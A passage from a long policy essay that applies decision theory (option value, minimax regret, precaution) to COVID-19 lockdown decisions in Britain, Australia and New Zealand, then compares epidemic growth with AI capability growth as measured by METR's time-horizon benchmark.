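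The size of option value varies from case to case, and economists have measured it in only a few. The OECD reports a study of forests in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues (2002), which found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but that ordinary questions about how to value the forest mattered considerably more. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the chance to learn more before committing was worth over 75% of the average amount respondents would pay.

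### When nobody knows the odds

Using the inequality requires a value for p, which nobody could agree on in January 2020. Policymakers can instead calculate how likely the threat would have to be for early action to be worthwhile. If F is the cost of a false alarm, this break-even probability is F ÷ (F + (k − 1)L). If it is 5%, ministers can agree to act even if they disagree about whether the threat's probability is 20% or 60%.

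Another approach, minimax regret, does not use probabilities. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed it in 1951. A choice's regret in given circumstances is how much worse it turns out than the best choice for those circumstances, and the rule selects the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest. In the following example, the whole measure costs 8, its first period costs 2, and L is 5. The middle columns show the total cost.

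| Policy | Harmless threat | Severe, k = 1.5 | Severe, k = 4 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act now and keep the measure to the end | 8 | 13 | 13 | 8 |
| Act now and review after one period | 2 | 13 | 13 | 2 |
| Wait one period | 0 | 15.5 | 28 | 15 |

Acting now with a review is the minimax regret choice. Waiting avoids a false-alarm loss of 2 if the threat is harmless, but adds 15 to the loss if the threat is severe and grows quickly. The probability of a severe threat at which the two options break even is about 12% when k is 4 and 44% when k is 1.5.

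When the only choice is between acting now and waiting, minimax regret recommends acting whenever a false alarm would do less damage than delay would add if the threat were real. An expected-value calculation would give the same result if it assigned the threat a probability of 50%, however remote the threat actually was. A government that followed the rule strictly would therefore act against a great many threats that never materialised.

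Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed robust decision-making, a method that does not rely on a single formula. *Radical Uncertainty and Artificial Intelligence* (Bun, 2023) summarises the approach as looking for strategies that perform well across many possible futures instead of trying to predict the most likely one. Analysts test each policy in many simulated futures, find the conditions under which it fails, and then try to improve it. In the example above, acting now with a review does badly if officials cannot tell after one period whether the threat is real, or can tell but cannot get the measure lifted. An analyst would therefore try to make the review more reliable before arguing further about p. The result still depends on which futures the analysts include and how much failure they will accept.

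In *Rational policymaking during a pandemic* (2021), Loïc Berger and colleagues apply ideas of this kind to COVID-19. They distinguish three kinds of uncertainty: uncertainty within a model, such as chance variation in how many people each patient infects; uncertainty about which of several models is right; and the possibility that all the models are wrong in some important way. They argue that even informal use of decision theory would make policy more responsible and transparent, because governments would have to say which uncertainties they had considered and how cautious they meant to be.

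In March 2020, models of Britain's epidemic gave different doubling times, and it was uncertain which model was right. SAGE's consensus gave ministers only the longer estimate. If ministers had also seen the three-day estimate, they could have asked which policy would do least badly under either. With a three-day doubling time, a week's delay would let the epidemic grow fivefold, which was a strong reason to act even for someone who thought that estimate only moderately likely to be right.

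### The fire-service rule

The fire-service rule of sending plenty of crews and standing some down later is an everyday version of this reasoning. The Swedish Corona Commission took the rule from an earlier Swedish inquiry into the country's response to the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami.

The rule works for fires because a false alarm does little harm and a fire grows quickly. Acting also produces evidence instead of hiding it, because the crews can see the fire when they arrive.

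The Corona Commission thinks early action in a pandemic can have a similar advantage, because strict measures at the start would give officials time to analyse how serious the threat is. Officials could also use that time to organise testing, contact tracing and places for people to isolate, open emergency stockpiles, and strengthen protection for those most at risk. On this view, the first measures are worth taking partly because they make later decisions better informed.

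Adopting strict measures early does not commit a government to keeping them. The commission supports strict early measures but doubts that long or repeated compulsory lockdowns are necessary. It considers the loss of freedom hard to defend except against very extreme threats, and it gives weight to whether people will accept the measures over time. Its advice therefore depends on the government lifting the measures, which is harder when officials cannot tell whether the threat has passed.

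### Can precaution forbid everything?

Legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle give no guidance. If the principle prohibits any action that might cause serious harm, it will often prohibit every option, because regulation creates risks of its own. People who think it gives a clear answer are usually looking at only some of the risks, typically the vivid or new ones.

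During the pandemic, someone could have invoked precaution against either the virus or lockdown. Hallett says in *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance* that lockdowns saved lives but also delayed the diagnosis of other illnesses, worsened inequalities and severely affected people's mental health. The Treasury in effect invoked precaution against lockdown when it opposed a circuit breaker lockdown in September 2020.

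Defenders of the principle can reply that the Rio Declaration's version is much weaker. It only removes uncertainty as an excuse for delay, so it does not prohibit every course of action. Sunstein accepts weak versions like this one but regards them as too obvious to settle difficult cases. That seems too dismissive. In 2020, Swedish officials held back on disease control because they lacked proven experience of the virus, which is the reasoning that the weak version rejects.

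Philosophers have also tried to make stronger versions consistent. Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) applies the principle only when people cannot reliably assess the probabilities, some options could end in catastrophe, and people care relatively little about what they might gain by taking the risk. This excludes most everyday risks, but it does not clearly settle the case for a lockdown, because people cared a great deal about what they stood to lose by it.

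Daniel Steel (2015), in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the principle must be applied consistently. Someone who uses it to justify a measure has to say how serious a harm must be, and how much evidence of it is enough, to justify acting. They must then apply the same standards to the harms the measure might cause. If those harms also meet the standards, they have to look for another measure. In March 2020 this would have meant requiring the same quality of evidence for predictions of lasting economic damage as for predictions of deaths.

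Sunstein's objection works against a rule that considers only one kind of harm, but it has little force against the act-or-wait inequality, which counts the harm from both false alarms and delay. He also supports his own, narrower precautionary principle for catastrophic risks, so the disagreement is more about which threats are bad enough to justify precaution than about whether any are.

### Ioannidis and Taleb

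Two well-known arguments from early 2020 drew opposite conclusions from the same poor data. On 26 January Joseph Norman, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who study complex systems and extreme risks, published a short note, *Systemic Risk of Pandemic via Novel Pathogens*. They argued that in a highly connected world a new disease could cause losses far beyond what recent experience suggested. They said governments should therefore restrict travel while the outbreak was still small, before they had good estimates of how dangerous it was, because failing to act early could do vastly more harm than the restrictions would.

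John Ioannidis, an epidemiologist at Stanford University, took the other side in March 2020 in *A fiasco in the making*, an essay for the health news site STAT (Ioannidis, 2020). He complained that nobody had reliable evidence on how many people had caught the virus. He thought anywhere from 0.05% to 1% of infected people might die, and that if the true rate was near the bottom of that range, locking down the world might be "totally irrational". He feared that lockdowns could last for months or years with unknown consequences, and asked for data on the chances of landing safely before the world decided to "jump off the cliff".

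Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, replied to Ioannidis in STAT that people already knew enough to act decisively. An extract in KFF Health News' *Different Takes* shows that he agreed with Ioannidis about the data and pointed out how little testing the United States had done, but the two disagreed about what to conclude from it.

If 80% of the UK's 67 million people had caught the virus, as in the government's worst case, Ioannidis's range of fatality rates would have meant between about 27,000 and 536,000 deaths. If the two ends were equally likely, the expected number would be about 280,000. Uncertainty over the fatality rate was therefore a weak reason to wait, unless the low end was far more likely. Knock and colleagues later estimated that about 1% of people infected in England at the start of the first wave died, which is the top of Ioannidis's range.

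According to *The Ioannidis Affair*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, critics seized on Ioannidis's suggestion that American deaths might be as low as 10,000, although his essay also said they could approach those of the 1918 influenza pandemic. The piece defends him and carries an editor's note listing several errors. The criticism was partly unfair because he had allowed for a disaster. But the United States passed 10,000 deaths in early April, about three weeks after his essay, which shows how little time there was to collect the data he wanted.

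Some of his concerns hold up better. He was right that random testing was urgently needed and that long lockdowns would do harm nobody had measured. In the model's terms, he thought C might be enormous and permanent, whereas Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb focused on L and k. Their argument also has a problem, because new pathogens appear regularly and few cause a pandemic. If the mere possibility of an extreme loss always justified restricting travel, governments would have to do so repeatedly, and the harm from false alarms would grow.

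The two sides were also judging different decisions. In late January, a government could still hope to slow the virus by limiting travel. By mid-March, the only measures likely to work quickly were far more expensive. Someone could support travel restrictions in January and share Ioannidis's fears about an open-ended lockdown in March without contradiction.

Ioannidis and colleagues continued the dispute later in 2020, writing that forecasts of the epidemic had failed badly and that policies based on them deserved little confidence. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo answered that single forecasts are nearly useless for quantities whose rare extremes dominate the average, and that good risk management does not depend on such forecasts. A wrong forecast therefore does not show that a precaution was unnecessary. But a government cannot decide which precaution to choose or when to end it from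 the extreme risk alone. It also needs the kind of data Ioannidis was asking for.

### The Omicron decision

Omicron, which scientists in southern Africa identified in November 2021, is a harder test of the theory because the British government held back and the outcome was relatively good. The *Consensus Statement on COVID-19, 7 December 2021* (2021) from SPI-M-O, SAGE's modelling subgroup, called the variant "deeply concerning". Omicron's genetic changes suggested that it might largely escape existing immunity, but nobody yet knew its full properties.

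A ministerial committee considered much the same evidence. Its minutes, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, describe the information as inconclusive. Cases were rising rapidly in South Africa and some patients were going into hospital, but Omicron might still prove milder than Delta. Ministers did not know how well boosters would protect people.

The government had published a "Plan B" that autumn in case the health service came under pressure, and on 8 December Johnson announced that England would adopt it. The plan included compulsory masks in more places and advice to work from home. *Prime Minister confirms move to Plan B in England* (Prime Minister's Office, 2021) gave a possible doubling time of only 2.5 to 3 days.

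A week later, SPI-M-O's *Consensus statement on COVID-19, 15 December 2021* (2021) put the doubling time at around two days, which would mean an elevenfold increase in a week. Omicron's effect on hospitals was not yet visible. Official slides published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry show that, if the government added nothing to Plan B, the modellers expected daily deaths to peak at 600 to 6,000 and daily hospital admissions at 3,000 to 10,000. They thought that keeping the wave below the level of January 2021 would require early and stringent action.

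The Cabinet met on 20 December for almost three hours and added no restrictions. According to The Independent's *Boris Johnson accused of ‘dither’ after delaying Covid restrictions*, ministers including the health secretary, Sajid Javid, were thought to want swift action. Others, led by Rishi Sunak, did not want to do many billions of pounds of economic damage before they knew how severe Omicron was. Johnson called the choice "very finely balanced". Two days later, SPI-M-O's *Consensus statement on COVID-19, 22 December 2021* (2021) still described severity as extremely difficult to estimate precisely.

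Sunak made an option value argument for waiting. It was reasonable to want to learn more before a lockdown caused losses that the country could not recover. But infections were also irreversible, and by the time hospital data could show whether Omicron was severe, it might have been too late for a lockdown to prevent most of the damage.

Omicron was less severe than earlier variants, and daily deaths stayed well below the lowest projected peak. The government had already introduced Plan B and accelerated booster vaccinations, which were useful whether the variant was mild or severe. Even so, an estimated 5 million people in the UK had the virus at the peak, according to the inquiry's summary, reproduced in *Covid Inquiry* (Owl, 2025). More than 30,000 people died with COVID-19 between November 2021 and June 2022.

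The UK Covid-19 Inquiry still saw "an element of risk" in how the four governments acted from July 2021 onwards. It thought a variant as dangerous as the earlier ones, or vaccines that gave weaker protection, would have led to disaster. The good outcome does not refute this, because if a threat has a 10% chance of being severe, waiting will turn out well nine times in ten, even when L is far more than 3C and waiting is the wrong choice.

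The inquiry's warning also doesn't prove that ministers should have ordered a lockdown on 20 December. Suppose the cost of a lockdown (C) equalled the loss remaining after prompt action (L). If a week's delay multiplied the loss by 11, acting would have been right at any probability above about 9%. But the modellers expected infections to peak between late December and January, so growth might soon have slowed anyway. If a week's delay only doubled the loss, the threshold would have been 50%. With severity still unknown, it was fair of Johnson to describe the choice as finely balanced.

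Hallett's stronger criticism is that the governments had no detailed contingency plans for a variant that could escape immunity, even though officials had repeatedly identified one as the biggest strategic risk. Plan B gave ministers in England measures they could introduce quickly, but the committee's minutes record a worry about using them without a clear exit strategy, because the public would want to know when the restrictions would end.

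## Why temporary measures were hard to end

When ministers worried in December 2021 about how Plan B would end, they had already been through a lockdown that began without an exit plan. Early action on thin evidence is easier to justify if the government can undo it when the threat turns out to be small. Governments could cancel most pandemic restrictions within days, but some governments kept them after the need had passed, and some of the harm continued after the restrictions ended.

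### Three meanings of "reversible"

People who call a measure reversible may mean that the government can legally lift it, that the government will lift it once it is no longer needed, or that its effects will disappear once it is lifted. Governments could nearly always lift pandemic measures legally, but they had more trouble lifting them on time and could do little about effects that had already set in.

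| Measure | Could the government lift it? | Did it do so promptly? | Did the effects end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auckland's 2021 lockdown | Yes | No, six days later than officials advised | People could move freely again, but some still distrust the government |
| School closures | Yes | Varied between countries and states | Many children remained behind |
| Australia's economic stimulus | Yes | No, it stayed too large through 2021 and 2022 | Debt and higher prices remained |
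| Powers in the UK's Coronavirus Act | Yes | Some ended early | Some moved into other laws |

People can go out the day a lockdown ends, but ending it does not give a child back a missed term of school or stop the growth of a tumour that a cancelled screening would have found.

### Britain's missing exit plan

According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, none of the UK's four governments entered the first lockdown with a strategy for when or how to leave it. The inquiry also said in *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* that they had not looked seriously enough at how a lockdown would affect vulnerable people or how closing schools would affect children.

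On 10 May 2020, nearly seven weeks into the lockdown, Johnson announced a "conditional plan" to begin lifting it in England. He told MPs the next day that he would reopen society gradually and "with the utmost caution", according to the statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Covid-19* (2020). Scotland and Wales rejected his new slogan, "stay alert", and kept telling people to stay at home, according to a news report published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry.

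The UK government had not stated its objectives clearly, so it was hard to tell when the lockdown had met them. If the aim was to keep hospitals from being overwhelmed, ministers could relax the rules once enough beds were free. If it was to hold infections down until a vaccine arrived, the rules might have to last for a year or more.

An exit plan can also stop a government from relaxing restrictions too soon. England lifted most of its restrictions in July 2020 against advice. The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland moved more gradually, but they also prepared too little for a second wave.

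### Australia stayed cautious too long

Australia's COVID-19 Response Inquiry approves of the country's governments restricting people's lives at the start without the evidence they would normally want, which gave them time to study the virus and prepare hospitals. Scott Morrison, then prime minister, told the panel that leaders had believed a good decision made late was deadly. About 900 people died with COVID-19 in Australia in 2020, and the panel thinks the country's death toll would have been several times larger without the early decisions.

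The panel criticizes governments for keeping to "better safe than sorry" after they had learned more about the virus and strengthened their hospitals. In its view, they continued to tolerate very few cases and gave too little weight to the effects on schooling, mental health and the economy.

Some of the reasons were organisational. National Cabinet, the forum in which the prime minister and state leaders made joint decisions, relied mainly on selected public health advice. The COVID-19 Response Inquiry considers this appropriate in the first phase but thinks it later caused unnecessary hardship. Morrison failed to get the state leaders to agree on a reopening plan, so each state decided for itself how to reopen. National Cabinet also announced that governments would jointly gather evidence on changes to isolation and quarantine, but they never did.

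Governments also knew little about which restrictions worked. Curfews, enforced quarantine and the closure of outdoor playgrounds had no existing evidence behind them, and the COVID-19 Response Inquiry says officials should have evaluated them while they were in force. *Review of Covid response finds Australians unlikely to accept lockdowns again* (Crowley, 2024) quotes the panel's finding that governments instead judged effectiveness from the total number of reported cases. If a state introduces a curfew, compulsory masks and travel limits in the same fortnight and cases then fall, the total cannot show whether the curfew helped. Without better evidence, keeping every restriction is the safer choice for a minister, who will probably never find out if the curfew was useless but is likely to be blamed for lifting it just before cases rise.

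The panel assessed how governments made and reviewed their decisions, but did not decide whether particular lockdowns were justified. Still, it concluded that some restrictions were "poorly justified in extent and/or duration".

### New Zealand changed strategy late

New Zealand began with an elimination strategy, which meant keeping the virus out of the country and stamping out any outbreaks. *Whītiki Aotearoa* (2026), the second-phase report of the NZ Royal Commission COVID-19 Lessons Learned, says the strategy saved many lives. It also repeats the first phase's finding that New Zealand spent less time in lockdown than many other countries. The commissioners consider most decisions appropriate but find that the government did not adapt early enough to later variants.

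The Delta variant reached the community in New Zealand in August 2021, and the country went into lockdown on the night of the 17th, as Long et al. note in *Reactions and Attitudes Towards the August 2021 Snap Lockdown*. Restrictions lasted longest in Auckland, the largest city, which was locked down for about 15 weeks. The government eventually gave up on eliminating the virus and tried instead to limit its spread and harm.

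According to RNZ's *Covid-19 response inquiry finds government's response effective but late, poorly communicated* (2026), the commission thinks officials should have started work on an alternative much earlier in 2021. Because they had not examined other options, it was hard to stop and rethink once Delta was spreading. The commission thinks they should have prepared for new variants and for an outbreak they could not contain, and set out the trade-offs each would bring.

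The first phase of the inquiry reached a similar conclusion in 2024. It found that the government was late to end its elimination strategy and gave people too little warning (Te Ao Māori News, *Government releases first Royal Commission Covid-19 report*, 2024). It also found no evidence that the modelling behind decisions on ending lockdowns in late 2021 accounted for vaccine protection wearing off. Ministers could therefore have misjudged the risk of reopening as well as the harm of waiting.

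The second report confirmed that Auckland's lockdown ran six days longer than Ashley Bloomfield, the director-general of health, had recommended, according to 1News' *Final Covid verdict* (2026). Simeon Brown, the current health minister, used this finding to attack his predecessors. Chris Hipkins, the COVID-19 response minister at the time, replied that decisions had followed the best evidence available. But after the first phase's report in 2024, he had accepted criticism of the long lockdown and said "We lost the room in Auckland", as Shepparton News reported. The six extra days were a small part of the 15-week lockdown, and the failure to prepare an alternative earlier that year probably mattered more because it left ministers with fewer choices throughout.

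Elimination is also a hard goal to abandon. For more than a year the government had treated every community case as a reason to act, and it then had to ask people to live with thousands of cases. The commission recommends that in a future pandemic the government present elimination as temporary from the start.

### What lasted

The virus posed little risk to children compared with older people, but many children lost a large amount of teaching. In a 2023 meta-analysis of 42 studies from 15 countries, Bastian Betthäuser, Anders Bach-Mortensen and Per Engzell estimated that pupils had fallen behind by about 35% of a normal school year's learning. The gap opened early in the pandemic, persisted, and was wider for poorer children. The estimate covers all the disruption of the period, including illness and stress at home, so school closures did not necessarily cause the whole gap.

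In Australia, the national committee of public health officials never recommended widespread school closures, but states moved to remote learning. The panel blames this partly on poor early communication, which left parents, teachers and unions unsure whether schools were safe. It says some children's mental health, attendance and results are still suffering.

Patients also missed routine care. Australia paused some cancer screening, and fewer people attended the appointments that remained. The panel cites modelling that projects 1,186 additional deaths from colorectal cancer by 2030 as a result, more than the number of Australians who died with COVID-19 in 2020. Many more people would have died in 2020 without the restrictions, and some patients would have avoided clinics anyway, so the restrictions may still have prevented more deaths than they caused. But deaths from missed care do not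 appear in daily case figures, and a government that watches only those figures will miss them.

Governments spent heavily to make the restrictions bearable. Australia announced 213.7 billion Australian dollars in economic support in March 2020 alone. The panel thinks that the initial support worked well, but that governments and the central bank continued to stimulate the economy too much in 2021 and 2022, which added to inflation. Jim Chalmers, the treasurer in the government that commissioned the inquiry, estimated that overcompensation added at least two percentage points to inflation at its peak, according to Crowley.

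New Zealand had similar trouble. Its royal commission found that about half of the 60 billion New Zealand dollars in the country's COVID-19 fund went on things unrelated to the pandemic. Brown says the Treasury advised from the start that spending should be "timely, temporary and targeted", as Gabel (2026) reports in *Covid-19 inquiry commission criticises length of Auckland lockdown and government spending*. Even if support payments end on a fixed date, the government still has to repay what it borrowed to fund them.

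Australians' trust in government rose at the start of the pandemic and then fell. The COVID-19 Response Inquiry lists several causes, including how strict the rules were, how long they lasted and how rarely governments explained them. Its public consultation found that mandatory measures, above all vaccine mandates, damaged trust the most. More than 90% of Australians had been vaccinated by the end of 2021, but the inquiry's panel links the mandates to a continuing reluctance to get vaccinated. The panel is particularly concerned that fewer children now receive their routine vaccines.

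In Britain, the conduct of people in government weakened some people's trust and their willingness to follow restrictions. Hallett cites a survey about "partygate", the scandal over social events in Downing Street during restrictions. In it, 46% of respondents said they were unlikely to follow any restrictions at Christmas 2021, and 21% of that group, or about one in ten of everyone surveyed, gave the government's rule-breaking as a reason. What people tell a pollster may differ from what they do. In May 2020, confidence in the UK government's handling of the pandemic fell in England after newspapers reported that Dominic Cummings had travelled to Durham during the lockdown. Welsh and Scottish respondents' confidence in their own governments did not fall in the same way, which suggests that the reports about Cummings caused the drop, rather than general weariness with lockdown.

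The Australian panel warns that governments cannot assume people will comply next time, and expects Australians to accept only "short, sharp lockdowns, if any at all". If it is right, a false alarm would lose governments some cooperation in the next emergency. But the prediction could be wrong. Before 2020, Australian planners left lockdowns out of their plans because they thought people would not obey them, but people obeyed them during the pandemic.

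### The case against lockdowns

Some critics object to the whole policy rather than to its length. *Fault lines*, a privately organised Australian review led by former senior official Peter Shergold, concluded that some lockdowns and border closures had been unnecessary and that schools should have stayed open, as InDaily Queensland's *Pandemic polemic* (2022) reports. According to the review, governments had also often overreached and had failed the most vulnerable people.

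In its final report, published in December 2024, the US House's Republican-led Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic concluded that prolonged lockdowns had greatly harmed the economy and people's health, especially that of the young. It also concluded that science had not justified long school closures, but it credited President Trump's early travel restrictions with saving lives.

Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee show in their book *In Covid's Wake* (2025) that planners wrote before the pandemic that the evidence for many restrictions was weak and warned of the harm these measures could do. Macedo and Lee think officials and scientists set these doubts aside in 2020 and dismissed people who raised them again. They also report that American states with stricter rules did not have clearly lower COVID-19 death rates before vaccines arrived.

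This last comparison is hard to interpret because states often tightened their rules in response to bad outbreaks, and people in states with looser rules also stayed at home by choice. The comparison therefore does not rule out that restrictions had an effect, but it is a good reason to doubt that keeping strict rules for many months saved large numbers of lives. Macedo and Lee's complaint about debate is stronger. The British and Australian inquiries also found that governments had neglected the harm restrictions would do, and officials who treat critics as irresponsible are less likely to notice such harm.

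The Swedish Corona Commission reached a more limited conclusion. It doubted that long or repeated compulsory lockdowns were necessary, but said Sweden should have acted earlier and more firmly. The Australian panel's position is similar. It praised a lockdown that governments ordered when they knew almost nothing, and criticised a curfew they kept after they could have tested it. These judgments are consistent, although Lucy Johnston calls the panel's conclusions "strangely contradictory" in a comment piece.

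Defenders of early action reply that restrictions lasted so long largely because they started late. Arnold and colleagues' estimate that starting a week earlier would have roughly halved the length of England's first lockdown supports them, as does New Zealand's shorter total time in lockdown. Hallett accepts that lockdowns did serious harm, but her UK Covid-19 Inquiry rejects the claim that the four governments were wrong to order one on 23 March 2020, because by then nothing milder seemed likely to prevent an unacceptable number of deaths.

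Australia acted early and had one of the world's lowest death rates in the first 18 months of the pandemic, yet Melbourne was coming out of its sixth lockdown in October 2021. Starting a lockdown early can shorten it, but a government that aims for almost no cases may have to impose another each time the virus returns, until enough people are vaccinated.

### How to make temporary measures end

An expiry date in law, often called a sunset clause, ends a measure unless someone acts to extend it. Under the one in the UK's Coronavirus Act 2020, most provisions were due to lapse after two years. Ministers also had to report on the provisions every two months, and the House of Commons voted every six months on whether to keep the temporary ones. The government had offered these votes to MPs who wanted the powers to end sooner, as Fowler (2021) explains in *Coronavirus Act renewal*.

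MPs renewed the powers by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 in March 2021. Parliamentary rules limited the renewal debate to 90 minutes, and in March 2021 the government combined it with three other pandemic items in a single debate of three and a half hours. The Speaker selected no amendments on either occasion, so MPs had to keep or reject every remaining temporary provision together. The Conservative MP David Davis had warned of this problem while the bill was going through Parliament, according to a briefing by CVRO (2021), a University of Birmingham group that studied pandemic reviews. He said MPs would feel obliged to approve one or two bad provisions along with the good ones, which would make the review "a rubber stamp".

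The two-monthly reports did not help MPs much. The legal scholar Fiona de Londras (2021) found in *Six-Monthly Votes on the Coronavirus Act 2020* that they were mostly descriptive, with little or nothing on rights and equality. For example, the Act let English local authorities reduce the care they gave vulnerable people, but the Politics.co.uk article *Will parliament demand accountability for the Coronavirus Act this time around?* notes that neither the Act nor the reports specified what standards authorities had to apply when they did so.

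The reviews still had some effect. By October 2021 the government had ended 13 provisions early, partly to reassure MPs that it was not keeping powers it did not need. But the Act made it easier to extend a power than to end one. Ministers could extend a provision at once and ask Parliament for approval afterwards, but they needed approval before they could end one early. In March 2021 the government identified 12 provisions to drop, and the regulations ending them did not become law until July. The government was also moving other provisions into permanent legislation, through bills on the courts and policing.

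The Coronavirus Act's most serious weakness as a safeguard was that ministers could restrict people's lives without it. Fowler counted 513 pandemic regulations and similar instruments, of which only 26 were made under the Act. Ministers imposed lockdowns, compulsory masks and self-isolation mainly under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which sets no time limit on regulations. Even after a vote against renewing the Coronavirus Act, ministers could still have ordered a lockdown.

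Ministers had also chosen not to use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which has much tighter limits. Regulations made under it lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days even with approval, unless ministers make them again. Hancock told the inquiry that the 30-day limit was one reason for not using the Act, since any lockdown was likely to last longer. A strict expiry clause in one law can therefore lead a government to use another law without one.

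Hallett recommends that emergency regulations include an expiry date, typically within two months. She also wants Parliament to vote on them before they take effect where possible, and within 21 days otherwise. In England, ministers used the urgent procedure, which lets regulations take effect before a vote, 118 times up to March 2022. They used it to make masks compulsory in shops and on public transport, after recommending them for weeks.

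An expiry date shortens a measure only if renewal is in real doubt. If regulations expire every two months and MPs renew them nine times out of ten whatever the evidence, they will last 20 months on average. If the chance of renewal is one in two, the average falls to four months.

MPs therefore need enough information and a real choice at each regular vote. De Londras and others have called for a separate debate with adequate time, and a proposal summarised in *The Political Quarterly* would let MPs keep some provisions and drop others. MPs would also have to use these votes to scrutinise the measures. *Parliament, the Pandemic, and Constitutional Principle in the United Kingdom*, a law journal article, attributes the weak scrutiny of the Coronavirus Act partly to MPs not making the most of the reviews and partly to limits the government imposed.

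Publishing the advice behind each extension would let MPs and the public check the decision against it. Australian governments rarely did this, and the inquiry found that people concluded their leaders did not trust them with the evidence. Openness does not guarantee that ministers will follow the advice. Auckland's lockdown ran past the date Bloomfield recommended, even though New Zealand's media reported this at the time. Ministers may have good reasons to depart from health advice, but when the advice is published they have to explain those reasons.

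Evaluating a measure while it is in force can show whether it is worth keeping. Australia reviewed JobKeeper, its wage subsidy, after three months and made changes that improved the scheme's second phase. Evaluating a curfew is harder because infections depend on many things. A government could lift the curfew in some districts a few weeks before others and compare them, but people travel between districts, and a small outbreak may produce too few cases for a clear answer. The government would also have to measure the harm the curfew does. The Australian panel found that governments were not collecting real-time data on how lockdowns affected mental health or how school closures affected children.

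Before imposing a measure, a government can also set a trigger for lifting it. The Australian panel recommends agreeing in advance on triggers for starting and standing down National Cabinet's emergency role, but it does not give numbers for ending a lockdown. New Zealand had a system of alert levels, which the first phase of its inquiry praised as "world-leading". People could see from the alert level which rules applied, but the system did not include a trigger for giving up elimination.

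Temporary measures were hard to end partly because a sensible trigger for lifting restrictions can go out of date. If vaccination cuts the share of infected people who die by 90%, a limit of 1,000 infections a day allows no more deaths than a limit of 100 did before. A government that kept the old limit would maintain restrictions for far less benefit. In 2021 the UK's governments avoided this mistake by weighing the number of infections against the growing protection from vaccines. A trigger based on hospital admissions would adjust to vaccination automatically, but admissions lag infections by about ten days, so a government that relied on them would need to relax restrictions in stages, far enough apart to see the effect of each.

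## Whether AI risk grows and stays hidden as an epidemic does

During the pandemic, governments could tie a trigger for action to infections or hospital admissions, because both rose and fell with the harm governments wanted to prevent. AI has no single number like that. For several years researchers have measured how capable AI models are, and officials have recently begun to publish counts of some kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks. Capability and each kind of harm have their own doubling times and detection lags. Models can improve exponentially while the harm they do grows at a different rate, or not exponentially at all.

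### How METR measures AI progress

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit research organisation. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes people when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. The human working time indicates how hard the task is, not how long the model takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out a task in many steps, are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

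The main version of the test has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each comes with written instructions and a program that marks the result. As Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe, METR timed skilled professionals on each task, usually about four times, and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts. The AI model then tries every task six times, and METR fits this curve to its successes and failures:

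log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log2(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. GPT-4's time horizon was about four minutes, and GPT-5's was about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so it didn't have an even chance on every task of that length.

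In January 2026 METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019 and every 131 days since 2023. An earlier estimate for the period since 2023, based on a smaller set of tasks, was 165 days. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the test in November with much longer, more open-ended tasks. They found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

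At the recent trend's doubling time of 131 days, the delay formula gives 6.9-fold growth over a one-year wait. An epidemic that doubles every three days grows that much in eight and a half days. Governments therefore have months to respond to AI progress where they had days in March 2020, but they can still get the doubling time wrong, as SAGE did. At the long-run trend's doubling time of 196 days, a one-year wait gives only 3.6-fold growth, so an official who relied on that trend would expect about half the growth that the recent one implies.

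Even specialists can underestimate how fast AI is improving. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The record at the time was about five hours, set by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Its successor, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours. By early March, Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

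### What the time horizon leaves out

METR's original tasks have become too easy for the best models. Cotra reports that the 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is about 12 times the bottom, which equals almost 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. Since May 2026, METR has warned that the test is unreliable above 16 hours. Laboratory capacity limited COVID-19 case counts in a similar way.

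For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's estimate instead. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to test the effect of such problems. Errors in the human times could make the time horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. As with incomplete case counts, an error that changes every figure by the same proportion does not affect the growth rate. An error that grew with the length of the task could affect it, for example if METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people.

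The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem. For AI models, tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential trend, but their result means that doublings do not all represent the same amount of progress.

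Most work is also less tidy than METR's tasks. In the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving at these tasks too. Newsroom America reports that the newest models' test designs are "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

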